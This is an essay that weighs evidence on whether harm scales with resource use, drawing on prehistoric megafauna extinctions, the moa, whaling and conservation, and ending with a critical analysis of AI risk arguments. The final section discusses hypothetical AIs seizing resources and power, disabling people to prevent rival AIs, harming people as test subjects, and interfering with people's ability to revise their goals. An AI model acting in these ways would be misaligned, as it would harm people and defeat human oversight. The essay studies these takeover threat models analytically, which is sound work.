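Every mammal carries two copies of its genome, one from each parent. At any stretch of the genome, both copies descend from a single copy in some shared ancestor and have collected mutations separately ever since. The more the two copies differ, the longer ago that ancestor lived.

In a well-mixed population of N animals, two copies of a stretch of genome have about a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. That is 1 in 2,000 for 1,000 animals and 1 in 200,000 for 100,000. If many stretches of a genome trace back to ancestors from the same period, the population was probably small then. Bergman and co-authors inferred past population sizes this way with a program called PSMC, using one animal per species. They converted generations into years using estimates of each species' mutation rate and generation length.

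*Genome-scale analysis of demographic history and adaptive selection* explains that the method cannot give precise estimates for very recent periods, which leave too few traces in a genome, and that the original study of human history covered only 2 million to 20,000 years ago. If the limit is similar for other mammals, their genomes reveal little about the last 20,000 years, when people spread through the Americas.

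A change in how a population is divided can also look like a change in its size. *Comparison of Single Genome and Allele Frequency Data Reveals Discordant Demographic Histories* describes a simulation that reproduced the humps in the human curve by varying how much ten subpopulations interbred, while keeping the total population constant. An animal from an isolated herd may have related parents, and so two similar genome copies, even if its species is numerous elsewhere.

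Bergman and colleagues reply that 139 species with such different habits are unlikely to have become more divided during the same short period. This is a reasonable answer, but anything that broke up many habitats at once could have divided them.

The totals are less reliable than the trend. Genomes are used to estimate an "effective" population size, which is usually much smaller than the real number of animals, and the researchers scaled it up using present-day counts. When they instead used historical estimates of 30 million bison and 27 million African elephants, the earlier total rose to 95 billion large mammals containing 3 billion tonnes of carbon. This is hard to believe because it exceeds the estimated mass of all animals alive today, from insects to whales.

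### Hunters or climate?

In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues mapped 177 large mammal species that died out worldwide or across a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They divided the continents into 229 regions and compared each region's losses with its climate and human history. Losses were lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved alongside the animals, and heaviest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, as in Australia and the Americas. Uruguay lost 78% of its large mammal species. Climate change added little to the explanation and was linked to extinction only in Eurasia, where the link was weak.

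But human history has only three categories in the analysis, and these largely follow the continents, so any other difference between Africa and South America could produce a similar pattern.

The timing of the losses is harder to explain without people. According to Svenning and colleagues, Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, the Americas began to lose theirs 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost the moa about 600 years ago. Each wave came around or after the time people arrived. Earlier ice ages were just as harsh but didn't disproportionately affect large animals. Some evidence also suggests that the last animals weren't starving. Tusks show that American mastodons matured at progressively younger ages during their last thousand years, a sign that they were well fed.

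The evidence for climate as a cause is strongest in particular regions. Sandom and colleagues cite an earlier review in which Anthony Barnosky and co-authors attributed most of the losses in Europe to climate. In the genetic study, large mammals in the Americas began to decline before the earliest known arrival of people. Bergman and colleagues suggest that the cooling climate may have started this decline and people continued it, or that people arrived earlier than the known sites indicate.

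The second possibility is plausible, because the first settlers were few and left little behind. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* examines this dating problem with a simulation. The simulation assumes that hunters caused the extinctions, so it isn't evidence that they did.

The two causes may also have worked together. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* uses earlier simulations by Steven Mithen, in which hunters had to kill more than 2.7% of a vigorous mammoth population each year to drive it to extinction, but only 0.35% of one in poor condition. A worsening climate could therefore make a previously sustainable level of hunting fatal. But mammoths had survived earlier warm periods, and the obvious difference in the last one was the presence of modern humans.

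Bergman and colleagues compared 32 statistical models of the population curves, and the best one used only the date of human arrival. This is weaker evidence that people caused the declines than it seems, because they modelled human impact as a trend that starts when people arrive, and climate as temperature and rainfall, which rise and fall repeatedly. A trend will usually fit a late decline better, whatever caused it.

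Jens-Christian Svenning also co-wrote all three studies that blame people for the extinctions, so the studies don't independently confirm one another. People are still the most likely main cause, because the extinctions followed them from one continent to the next and affected the kinds of animal most vulnerable to hunting. But the extinctions were rarely quick. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, and Svenning and colleagues reject the old "blitzkrieg" theory in favour of slow attrition.

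### How little the hunters used

The figures in this section are rough estimates. Suppose that five million people were alive just before farming began. Nobody counted them, so this number could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

If each of the five million people ate 10 megajoules a day (about 2,400 kilocalories), together they ate an average of about 0.6 gigawatts. Potential NPP is about 70 terawatts, so their food contained about 1/120,000 of the energy in the land's plant growth. With ten million people, the fraction would have been about 1/60,000.

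This share is too low as a measure of resource use, because animals eat much more than they yield as meat. Suppose people got half their food energy from meat and wasted half of every carcass, and each joule of carcass took 50 joules of plants to produce. Each person would then have needed about 505 megajoules of plant growth a day instead of 10, which raises the share to about 1/2,400 (0.04%).

Early hunters could have appropriated far more plant growth through fire than through food. Based on estimates by Haberl and colleagues, human-caused fires burned roughly 2% to 3% of potential plant growth in 2000. If early hunters burned the same share, fire would account for nearly all the plant growth they appropriated. Their total would no longer be tiny, though it would still be only about a tenth of the modern figure.

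Competition for food can't explain the losses. Large mammals now use about 8.2 petajoules less energy a day than they once did, more than 160 times what five million people would have eaten. Barnosky's idea of a fixed energy supply could explain the losses only if people had eaten far more than they did.

### The moa

Uncertain dates and a changing climate complicate an argument about the last 50,000 years. The moa, however, died out within a few generations of human settlement, while New Zealand's climate was fairly stable.

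Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014) reports that people on the South Island began hunting moa after about 1314, according to radiocarbon dates of eggshells. The birds were gone from the island's lowlands by the end of that century, and from the whole country probably by 1425.

Richard Holdaway and co-authors calculated how many people lived in New Zealand when the last moa died. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* reports at most 2,000, and the press release *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014) reports at most 2,500. New Zealand covers about 268,000 square kilometres, so even 2,500 people would be fewer than one per 100 square kilometres. If the country's plants grew at the world's average rate, the food of 2,500 people contained about 1/500,000 of the energy in that growth.

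A separate team led by George Perry estimated how much hunting it would have taken to wipe out the moa. According to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction*, they started with 58,000 moa and 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1% a year. If each person killed about five birds a year, the moa would be gone within 200 years. At that rate, the settlers would kill 500 birds in the first year, or 0.9% of the moa. After a century, 270 settlers would kill 1,350 a year. The yearly kill would reach 3,700 by the end of the second century if enough birds were left.

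Later work points to a larger founding group. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, simulated the settlement of New Zealand thousands of times and kept the runs that best matched dated archaeological sites and the estimated population in 1769. In the best runs, about 500 people arrived between 1233 and 1257, and their numbers grew by 1% a year. At that rate, the population would have reached about 3,100 by 1425. This is more than Holdaway's estimate but still about one person per 100 square kilometres. If 500 founders had each killed five birds in the first year, they would have killed more than 4% of the moa, so an even lower kill per person could have wiped out the moa in the same time.

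*Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* (Wood, Herrera and colleagues, 2016) attributes the country's early extinctions to intense hunting together with the clearing of forest by fire. Tomlinson and colleagues add the Pacific rat, which the settlers brought with them, and report that at least 40 of 131 species found only in New Zealand died out before Europeans came.

If burned vegetation is counted, the settlers could have appropriated far more plant growth than their food alone suggests. Perry's calculation suggests that hunting alone would have been enough to wipe out the moa, but it doesn't rule out that the fires hastened their extinction.

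### Why small losses were enough

Large animals usually breed slowly. A herd of 1,000 might produce 60 young a year and lose 40 animals to age, accidents and disease, so hunters could kill 20 a year without shrinking it. If they kill 30, the herd shrinks by 10 in the first year, a loss too small to notice. But a smaller herd produces fewer young, so if the hunters keep killing 30 a year, the last animals die in the 56th year. A population of 1,000 rabbits that can double in a year would replace 30 deaths in about two weeks.

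The outcome depends on whether the kill stays at 30 a year. If the hunters live on this herd alone, they go hungry as it shrinks. Some starve or leave, and the kill falls. If the kill stays at 3% of the herd each year, about 570 animals are still alive after 56 years. If it drops below 2%, the herd recovers. Hunters who can fall back on fish, seeds or smaller game have no such check on their numbers, and they can go on killing any large animal they meet.

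Yeakel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic*, modelled what ecologists call a subsidized predator, in this case one that eats one kind of plant-eater and also gets part of its food from a source that never runs down. In the model, even a small subsidy causes the largest plant-eaters to die out. As the subsidy supplies more of the predator's growth, smaller species die out too, and with a large enough subsidy no plant-eater of any size survives. Yeakel and colleagues suggest that even a little plant food in the human diet could have led to the extinction of the largest animals. However, they based the model on meat-eating mammals and their usual prey, so applying it to people with spears and fire is an extrapolation.

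New Zealand's settlers had plenty of food besides moa. They grew crops, and the coasts had seals and large seabird colonies. Many archaeologists think that people on the South Island moved north once the moa and other wild foods ran out, though Tomlinson and colleagues could not reproduce this move in their simulations.

Rarity can protect the last animals of a species, because hunters may stop looking for something they seldom find. But it gives little protection if hunters are looking for other food anyway and kill the rare animal when they come across it.

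The five million people ate only 1/120,000 of the energy in plant growth, but they would have used about three-quarters of what the large animals they hunted could replace each year. If meat contains 6 megajoules per kilogram, a person who gets half of a 10-megajoule daily diet from meat eats about 0.8 kilograms of it a day, which takes 1.7 kilograms of animal if half the carcass is wasted. For five million people, that is 3 million tonnes of animals a year. The megafauna of the genetic study once weighed about 200 million tonnes, and at the imaginary herd's rate of 2% they could replace 4 million tonnes a year.

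A kill of 3 million tonnes is 1.5% of the animals' total mass. In Mithen's simulations, mammoths could survive such a loss only if they were in good condition. Hunters also preferred some species to others, and the preferred species would have lost more than 1.5%.

### Were the hunted animals bystanders?

Someone who believes that harm scales with resource use can object that people killed mammoths and moa to eat them, whereas the argument about resource use concerns animals that lose their food or living space. An agent with no use for an animal's body would have no reason to hunt it.

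The objection is right about the hunted animals. The moa are no evidence that taking a little plant growth does great harm, because the settlers barely competed with them for it. But anyone who makes this objection has to give up the broad claim that harm is proportional to resource use, and say instead that this is true only when the agent has no direct use for its victims.

Hunting also harmed bystanders, species that the hunters did not target. Svenning and colleagues list species that probably died out because the large animals they depended on were gone, among them scavenging birds in the Americas, large dung beetles and a large vampire bat. Some small antelopes may have vanished because nothing was left to graze down the coarse grass. In New Zealand, the settlers' rats harmed native animals that nobody was hunting. Most of these species lost prey, carcasses, dung or open pasture that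 they needed, although the hunters had captured almost none of the plant growth that those resources depended on.

Damage per unit of resource use can therefore differ enormously between populations. Leaving fire aside, the five million hunters took about 0.04% of potential plant growth a year, and people in 2000 took nearly 600 times as much. If annual harm rose in proportion to that use, losses that take a century today would have taken the hunters almost 60,000 years. The moa died out in little more than a century, though the people hunting them took even less plant growth. How long a hunted species lasts depends much more on how fast it breeds and what else the hunters can eat than on how much energy the hunters use.

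## Do intentions change the harm when resource use is large?

Intentions have both reduced and increased the harm. People who wanted to protect animals have made shipping, fishing and farming less damaging without giving them up, while others have used very few resources to wipe out animals they wanted gone. But goodwill has made much less difference to the total loss of wildlife, because it usually has little influence on what people do when they would have to sacrifice something.

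A strict test of whether intentions change the harm compares people who take the same amount of a resource but differ in how much they care about those harmed. A looser test also counts cases where concern led people to take less. The end of industrial whaling fits only the looser test, because the whales were the resource and people protected them by taking fewer.

### The industrial catch

For centuries, blue and fin whales swam too fast for whalers in sailing and rowing boats to catch. That changed from about 1890, when Norwegians developed steam-powered boats with harpoon cannons, according to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s*. Just before the First World War, companies began to use floating factories, which processed whales at sea and could work in southern waters that nobody had hunted before.

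*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates from official catch records and other sources that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 2.05 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Fin whales (874,068) and sperm whales (761,523) made up more than half the total. When one species became scarce, whalers turned to another.

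The Soviet Union killed 534,204 of these whales and concealed a third of the kills. Researchers corrected the figures with the help of Soviet biologists who had secretly kept copies of the true records, according to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015). Soviet fleets had killed 762 North Pacific right whales but declared 11.

The catch peaked in the 1960s, when whalers killed 703,000 animals. By Our World in Data's figures, blue whales fell from 340,000 to 5,000 and fin whales from 762,000 to 110,000, while the much smaller minke whales declined by only 20%. Whaling was the main reason the mass of marine mammals fell by about 70% after 1850.

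### Concern, scarcity and substitutes

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946, but its members didn't keep to its quotas. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Rocha and colleagues, quoted in MiNDFOOD, calculate that 99.1% of the whales killed in the twentieth century were already dead by the time of the vote. Whalers killed about 24,000 more before the century ended, roughly as many as they had killed every four months in the 1960s.

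The whale catch had been falling for years before the moratorium. Our World in Data attributes this to two causes that didn't depend on concern for whales: scarcity, which made each whale more expensive to find, and cheaper substitutes for whale oil and bone.

Breakthrough Journal's *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* argues that vegetable oils and fossil fuels were already displacing whale oil in the United States before drillers struck petroleum in Pennsylvania, and that kerosene then completed the shift. In *Modern Whaling*, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) also link the decline of American whaling in the late nineteenth century to a weak market for oil.

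But the article accepts that the oil age later raised demand for whales, and the peak catch became three times as high. Industry wanted whale oil for lubricants and cosmetics, and chemists learned to harden it into margarine. Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental problems* concludes that replacements weren't enough to save whales, which survived only because of the International Whaling Commission (IWC).

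Today's whale catch is small largely because demand is weak. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Japan consumed around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now consumes about 5,000. Norway allows its whalers 1,400 minke whales a year, but they usually take far fewer, so the quota isn't what usually limits them. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because they weren't profitable enough, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Its whalers killed 80 fin whales in 2026, and its government is considering a permanent ban.

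The effect of protection is clearer in gray whales. Apart from some subsistence hunting, they have been protected since the 1930s, when the industry as a whole was still growing. The IWC now puts the eastern North Pacific population at about 20,000. The recovery began decades before the general collapse in demand, so that collapse can't explain it. But earlier hunters had left so few gray whales that the industry lost little by sparing them.

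Weak demand also does little to protect the rarest species, because whalers may kill them while hunting common ones, much as hunters on land did. Most likely, scarcity and substitutes ended most of the hunting, while legal protection kept whalers from killing off the survivors and from returning as numbers grew. Governments still support the ban. At the IWC's meeting in autumn 2026, a resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling failed (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

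### Which whales came back

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the mass of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades. The recovery has been very uneven. The table combines the IWC's population summaries with figures from Discover Wildlife's *Comeback for humpback whales*, Cebu Daily News' *Whale supergroup shows rebound from hunting but Iran war endangers them* and CBS News' *Latest right whale population estimate is "positive news" for critically endangered species* (2025). The latest figure for North Atlantic right whales comes from NEPM's *North Atlantic right whale population struggles to rebound* (2026).

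| Population | Earlier numbers | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, western South Atlantic | 27,000 before whaling, about 450 at the lowest | 25,000 |
| Humpback, whole Southern Hemisphere | under 10,000 at the height of whaling | over 96,000 (2015) |
| Southern right whale | 70,000–100,000 before whaling | about 14,000 (2009) |
| Antarctic blue whale | perhaps 200,000–300,000 before whaling | over 2,000 (1990s and early 2000s) |
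| North Atlantic right whale | under 300 in the early 1990s, nearly 500 around 2010 | 382 |
| North Pacific right whale, eastern side | no figure | about 30 |

Some of these counts are decades old, and nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for sperm whales. Seven of the 14 species of great whale are still endangered or vulnerable.

A population can remain small for decades even when protection works. *The Impact of Whaling on the Ocean Carbon Cycle* gives a typical recovery rate for large whales of about 6% a year. At that rate, 2,000 Antarctic blue whales would take about 80 years to become 200,000. Southern humpbacks started from a larger remaining population, and in many areas they have increased by 7% to 12% a year.

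### A whale that nobody hunts

The North Atlantic right whale comes closer to meeting the strict test. Commercial hunting mostly ended in the 1930s, and people now kill the whales unintentionally, by hitting them with ships and entangling them in fishing ropes. Boston 25 News' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* reports that the population fell by about 25% between 2010 and 2020. Warmer water had moved the tiny animals that the whales eat, and the whales followed them into areas without protection from ships and nets.

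The latest estimate of 382 is seven lower than the previous year's, but the margin of error is 11, so the population may not have changed. The population includes only 73 breeding females.

Shipping companies can deliver the same cargo at a lower speed. In 2008 the United States began requiring large ships to slow down in certain areas during seasons when right whales are likely to be there. Paul Conn and Gregory Silber (2013), in *Vessel speed restrictions reduce risk of collision-related mortality for North Atlantic right whales*, combined ship-tracking data with records of past collisions. They estimated that the rule had cut the risk of fatal collisions in those areas by 80% to 90%. This estimate comes from a model because deaths are too rare and too often unseen to count precisely. But the mechanism is simple, and harm to whales per voyage fell while shipping continued.

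Fishing crews could similarly use gear without long ropes in the water. Goodwill can therefore reduce the damage per unit of resource use, so the claim that intentions make no difference when the same amount of resources is taken is false.

### Conservation on land

The broadest evidence comes from *The positive impact of conservation action* (Penny Langhammer and co-authors, 2024), which pooled 186 studies with 665 trials. Each trial compared what happened with a conservation measure to what happened, or would probably have happened, without it. In two-thirds of the trials, the measure improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline.

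Some of these measures reduce capture, for instance by stopping people from clearing a forest. Others, such as removing rats from an island where seabirds nest, leave it unchanged, and only these are relevant to the strict version. The two-thirds figure may also be too favourable, because successful projects are more likely to be published in a journal, and a measure that merely slows a decline counts as a success.

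It is hard to measure how much forest protected areas save, because governments often put parks on steep or remote land that nobody wanted to farm, where the forest might have survived anyway. To account for this, Kwaw Andam and co-authors (2008) compared protected forest in Costa Rica with unprotected forest that had similar soil, slope and access to roads. They calculated that about 10% of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection. Simpler comparisons gave much larger estimates.

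Worldwide, the results are weaker. Jonas Geldmann and co-authors (2019) compared 12,315 protected areas with similar unprotected land, using maps of population, farmland and night-time lights, and found that protection had not, on average, reduced human pressure. Hannah Wauchope and co-authors (2022) tracked waterbirds at 1,506 protected areas before and after protection, and at similar unprotected sites over the same years. Some populations did better and others worse. Protection alone often changed little, and birds were more likely to benefit where managers actively looked after them or their habitat.

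A change in attitude can help large carnivores live on heavily used land, as it has in Europe. Guillaume Chapron and co-authors (2014) compiled national counts and found about 17,000 brown bears, 12,000 wolves and 9,000 lynx. Roughly a third of mainland Europe had at least one resident species of large carnivore, mostly outside protected areas. Cecilia Di Bernardi and co-authors (2025) estimated that there were at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier.

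People still took a large share of Europe's potential plant growth in 2020, 36% by the estimate of Matej and colleagues. Across the industrial West, the share was lower in 1910 than in the 1980s and after, yet people were shooting and poisoning wolves out of much of western Europe in the earlier period, and wolves came back in the later one. Legal protection helped them return, but so did farmers abandoning marginal land and deer becoming more plentiful. Tolerance can also be reversed. In 2025 the European Union weakened the wolf's legal protection, which makes it easier for member states to allow hunting.

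### How much concern there is

People protect a good deal of nature by area. The *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, found that protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea. Governments have promised to protect 30% of each by 2030.

They spend much less than these percentages might suggest. *Financing Nature* (2020), by Andrew Deutz and co-authors, put worldwide spending on conservation in 2019 at $124 billion to $143 billion, or about 0.15% of world GDP. It estimated the need at $722 billion to $967 billion a year, around 1% of GDP. Governments spent two to four times as much on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that damage nature as the world spent on protecting it.

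Spending is only a rough measure of concern, because some protections cost governments very little. A ban on shooting wolves is one example, though it may cost shepherds a lot.

Governments have done poorly against their official biodiversity targets. In 2010 they agreed on 20 goals for 2020, called the Aichi targets. The UN's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) concluded that the world had fully met none of them and partly met six. One of the six was the target for protected areas. Governments came close to protecting the target amount of land but did less well at choosing and managing it.

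Wildlife has kept declining even though large majorities say they value it. This is mostly evidence that people give wildlife little weight when it conflicts with other things they value. It doesn't establish that intentions don't matter, because stronger concern might achieve more.

Hardly anyone wants the right whale to die out, yet Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales* (2026) reports that the United States has paused new protective measures until 2028. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the pause to 2035, whose supporters want to spare the fishing industry rules they consider burdensome. The whales' interests carry some weight in this dispute, but less than the cost of new gear and slower boats.

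Distance weakens concern further. A person who buys lobster in a restaurant doesn't see the rope that held the trap, and a European who eats beef may never learn which forest the cattle replaced. Even buyers who cared often couldn't tell a harmful product from a harmless one.

Even strong concern can fail to prevent harm if too many people have to share it. When one whaling fleet spared a whale, another could kill it, so a captain who held back lost income and might save no whales. The International Whaling Commission's early quotas had this problem, and the Soviet Union's false catch reports show how one country can undo much of the good done by other countries' restraint. The later moratorium on commercial whaling worked better, partly because a complete ban is easier to check than a quota and partly because few countries still had much to lose.

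### Restraint out of self-interest

People also protect nature because they need it. A city that keeps loggers out of the forest above its reservoir wants clean water, and the woodpeckers benefit by accident. Such cases don't show whether people have goodwill toward nature, because an indifferent optimizer would also protect the forest for as long as it needed the water.

The IWC itself began this way. Its founding treaty aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), by the mathematician Colin Clark, explains why such self-interest protects a hunted species less than one might expect.

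Suppose one company owns 1,000 whales, each worth $10,000 in profit, and the population grows by 4% a year. The company can kill 40 whales a year forever and earn $400,000 annually. Or it can kill all of them now, invest the $10 million at 6%, and earn $600,000 a year. If profit is all that matters, the company should kill every whale. The conclusion changes if the last whales are so hard to find that hunting them loses money, or if the population grows faster than the invested money, though many whales breed too slowly for that.

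Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, studied the bowhead whales that early Dutch whalers hunted in the eastern Arctic. They asked whether rules designed purely to maximize the industry's profit would also have preserved the whales. They found that such rules would have done so under the assumptions that fisheries models commonly use, but they consider those assumptions implausible for this hunt.

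Pauly, Watson and Alder (2005) argue in *Global trends in world fisheries* that when fishing was sustainable, it was usually because people couldn't reach a large part of the stock, and rarely because of deliberate policy. Fishers who seemed to show restraint often lacked the means to catch more. Industrial fleets later entered the areas where fish had been out of reach.

### When people want an animal gone

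People who are hostile to a species can do it great harm while using very few resources. Between 1888 and 1909, the government of Tasmania paid 2,184 bounties, about 100 a year, for thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. At roughly 17 kilograms each, the thylacines killed weighed less than two tonnes a year in total, on an island of 68,000 square kilometres. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

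Settlers also killed thylacines without claiming bounties, and their farms took habitat and prey. Thomas Prowse and co-authors (2013) simulated the population and found that hunting and the loss of habitat and prey could together explain the extinction, without the epidemic that some people had proposed. The thylacine is therefore good evidence that ill will adds to the harm of farming, but not that the bounties alone would have caused the extinction.

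Smallpox is a clearer example, in which the harm fell on a virus. The World Health Organization's final campaign, from 1967 to the last natural case in 1977, cost about $300 million. Health workers found outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, which deprived the virus of new hosts. They eliminated it from nature without using any appreciable share of the planet's plant growth.

Attempts to wipe out a species don't always succeed. Americans have shot, trapped and poisoned coyotes for more than a century, yet coyotes now live in far more of North America than when the killing began. They breed quickly, eat almost anything and have benefited from the loss of wolves. The thylacine, by contrast, had few young and lived on one island, and smallpox infected only humans. At the same low level of resource use, hostility greatly increases the harm when the victim has no refuge and can't replace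 its losses.

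## How do arguments about AI get from resource acquisition to human harm?

Most of these arguments hold that a capable AI will acquire resources whatever its goal is, and that people will lose what they need because the AI gives them no weight. The least secure step is the claim that an AI would take so much that people couldn't live on the rest. This is much harder to show than the claim that more resources would help with most goals, which is fairly easy to support.

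### The argument in numbered steps

1. A capable AI pursues some goal.
2. More resources serve almost any goal, so the AI acquires them.
3. The resources it acquires include some that humans need.
4. The AI gives no weight to what happens to humans.
5. Nobody can stop it.
6. Therefore humans lose what they need.

The second premise is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The first two premises concern throughput in the harm formula, the third concerns overlap, and under the fourth the AI has no reason to limit the damage.

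The five premises don't specify how much an AI would take. They could all be true of an AI that took 1% of the world's farmland for solar panels, and people would still have food. To reach catastrophe, the argument needs a stronger second premise, that the AI will keep acquiring resources until too little remains.

Some of these arguments are about power rather than resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that developers have strong incentives to build capable AI agents, and find it much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe agents would then seek power over people, until people had no power left. Losing power and losing resources are different harms, because people can suffer either one without the other.

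### Who argued for which step

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an early case for the second premise. He argued that advanced AI systems would behave roughly like rational economic agents, so they would protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He was responding to the intuitive view that an AI with a harmless goal must be harmless. He compares an AI without goals that oppose these drives to a human sociopath, rather than to people in their treatment of animals, and notes that societies use laws to restrain people's own drive to acquire things.

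The best-known statement of the fourth premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (Yudkowsky 2007). The AI he had in mind could rearrange matter atom by atom and rebuild the solar system, and nobody could oppose it, so his scenario already includes the fifth premise.

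Taken literally, the remark treats people as the resource, as moa were to the settlers of New Zealand. Human bodies are a tiny share of the planet's matter, so the more serious worry is that the AI would take the land, sunlight and air that people need. In a later list of premises, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would have to give up other uses of resources to leave people alive. The economist Caplan (2016) replied to the list point by point and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

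In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined instrumental convergence, the idea that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He reasoned that even an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that people are a resource and possibly a threat. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and called them speculative.

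In the preface to his book, Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that people's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. He also describes people dying from habitat destruction as an AI covers the Earth with solar panels, reactors and factories.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the gorilla problem. Ancestors of the gorilla gave rise to the human line, and the gorillas' future now depends on what people allow. The example supports the fifth premise well, because gorillas can't stop loggers or hunters. It gives less support to the idea that harm grows with resource use, since hunters can empty a forest of animals while using very little of its resources.

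Another of Russell's examples doesn't depend on competition for resources. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours to test the millions of compounds it has come up with. People suffer because they are useful as test subjects, and they would suffer just as much if the AI ran on a single small power station.

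The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page on instrumental convergence. It compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need fuel, and makes no comparison with animals. It also gives a reason for conflict that Omohundro's economics doesn't require, which is that people could build a second superintelligence, and the first would have to share with it. The first AI would therefore have an urgent reason to disable people, however little of their land it wanted. This route to harm depends on what people might do, and it could be deadly while the AI is still small.

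### A fixed budget and an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, expressed part of the argument mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on one limited budget. The person gives an AI an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the AI maximizes that objective within the budget.

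For example, suppose 100 units of land are divided between x units for computers and y units for food. Suppose also that the true value to people is log x + log y, using natural logarithms, so an extra unit of either kind of land matters more when there is little of it. The AI's objective is x alone.

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.78 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
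| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

If the AI starts with x at 20, people gain as x rises until the land is evenly split, and they are worse off than at the start only once x passes 80. The loss then accelerates, and true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. The last step in the table raises x by about a hundredth of one percent and lowers true value by 4.6 units, more than ten times what people gained as x rose from 20 to 50. The AI takes this step because its objective includes the tiny gain in x but not the loss in true value.

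The general theorem needs several conditions. The objective must omit at least one attribute, rise whenever an attribute it includes rises, and stay fixed while the AI maximizes it. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. For any level of value to people, the possible states that are at least that good must also form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level.

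If all this holds and the omitted attribute can fall far enough, true value eventually stays at or below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition on compact sets fails, an AI can push at least one incomplete objective to its limit while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A catastrophe requires both that people can't replace what they lose and that the AI can take nearly all of it. If people in the example valued simply x + y, each unit of computing land would make up for a lost unit of farmland, and true value would stay at 100 throughout. If instead the AI couldn't take 30 units of the farmland, x would stop at 70 and true value at 7.65, close to the best possible. The theorem assumes that value is also defined for negative amounts, so the logarithms illustrate it but aren't a strict case of it.

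The loss can also be moderate. In the paper's example, a website ranks posts, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and total value is the sum of the amounts. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Its total is 14.1, which is 29% below the best, and this counts as the same kind of failure in the model.

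Two remedies work in the model. The first is to require the AI to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable objective is a real gain. The second is to keep revising the objective. In the land example, people could let the AI expand to x = 50 and then tell it to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the AI works slowly compared with how often people check, wastes nothing and doesn't interfere with people's ability to change its instructions. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise.

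### Goals that can be satisfied

The theorem doesn't cover a goal with a stopping point. Suppose the AI's goal requires 60 units of land for computing, and more land wouldn't help. It takes 60 and leaves 40 for food. True value is then 7.78, almost the maximum, even though the AI gives farmland no weight. Human demand for food also has a stopping point, in part.

However, the 40 are safe only if the AI takes only what it uses. The model treats the budget as an upper limit, so land can go to waste. If an indifferent AI poisons 35 units while building on its 60, people are left with 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out for some of their results by assuming the AI is "efficient", meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise one in its objective, but an indifferent AI need not be efficient.

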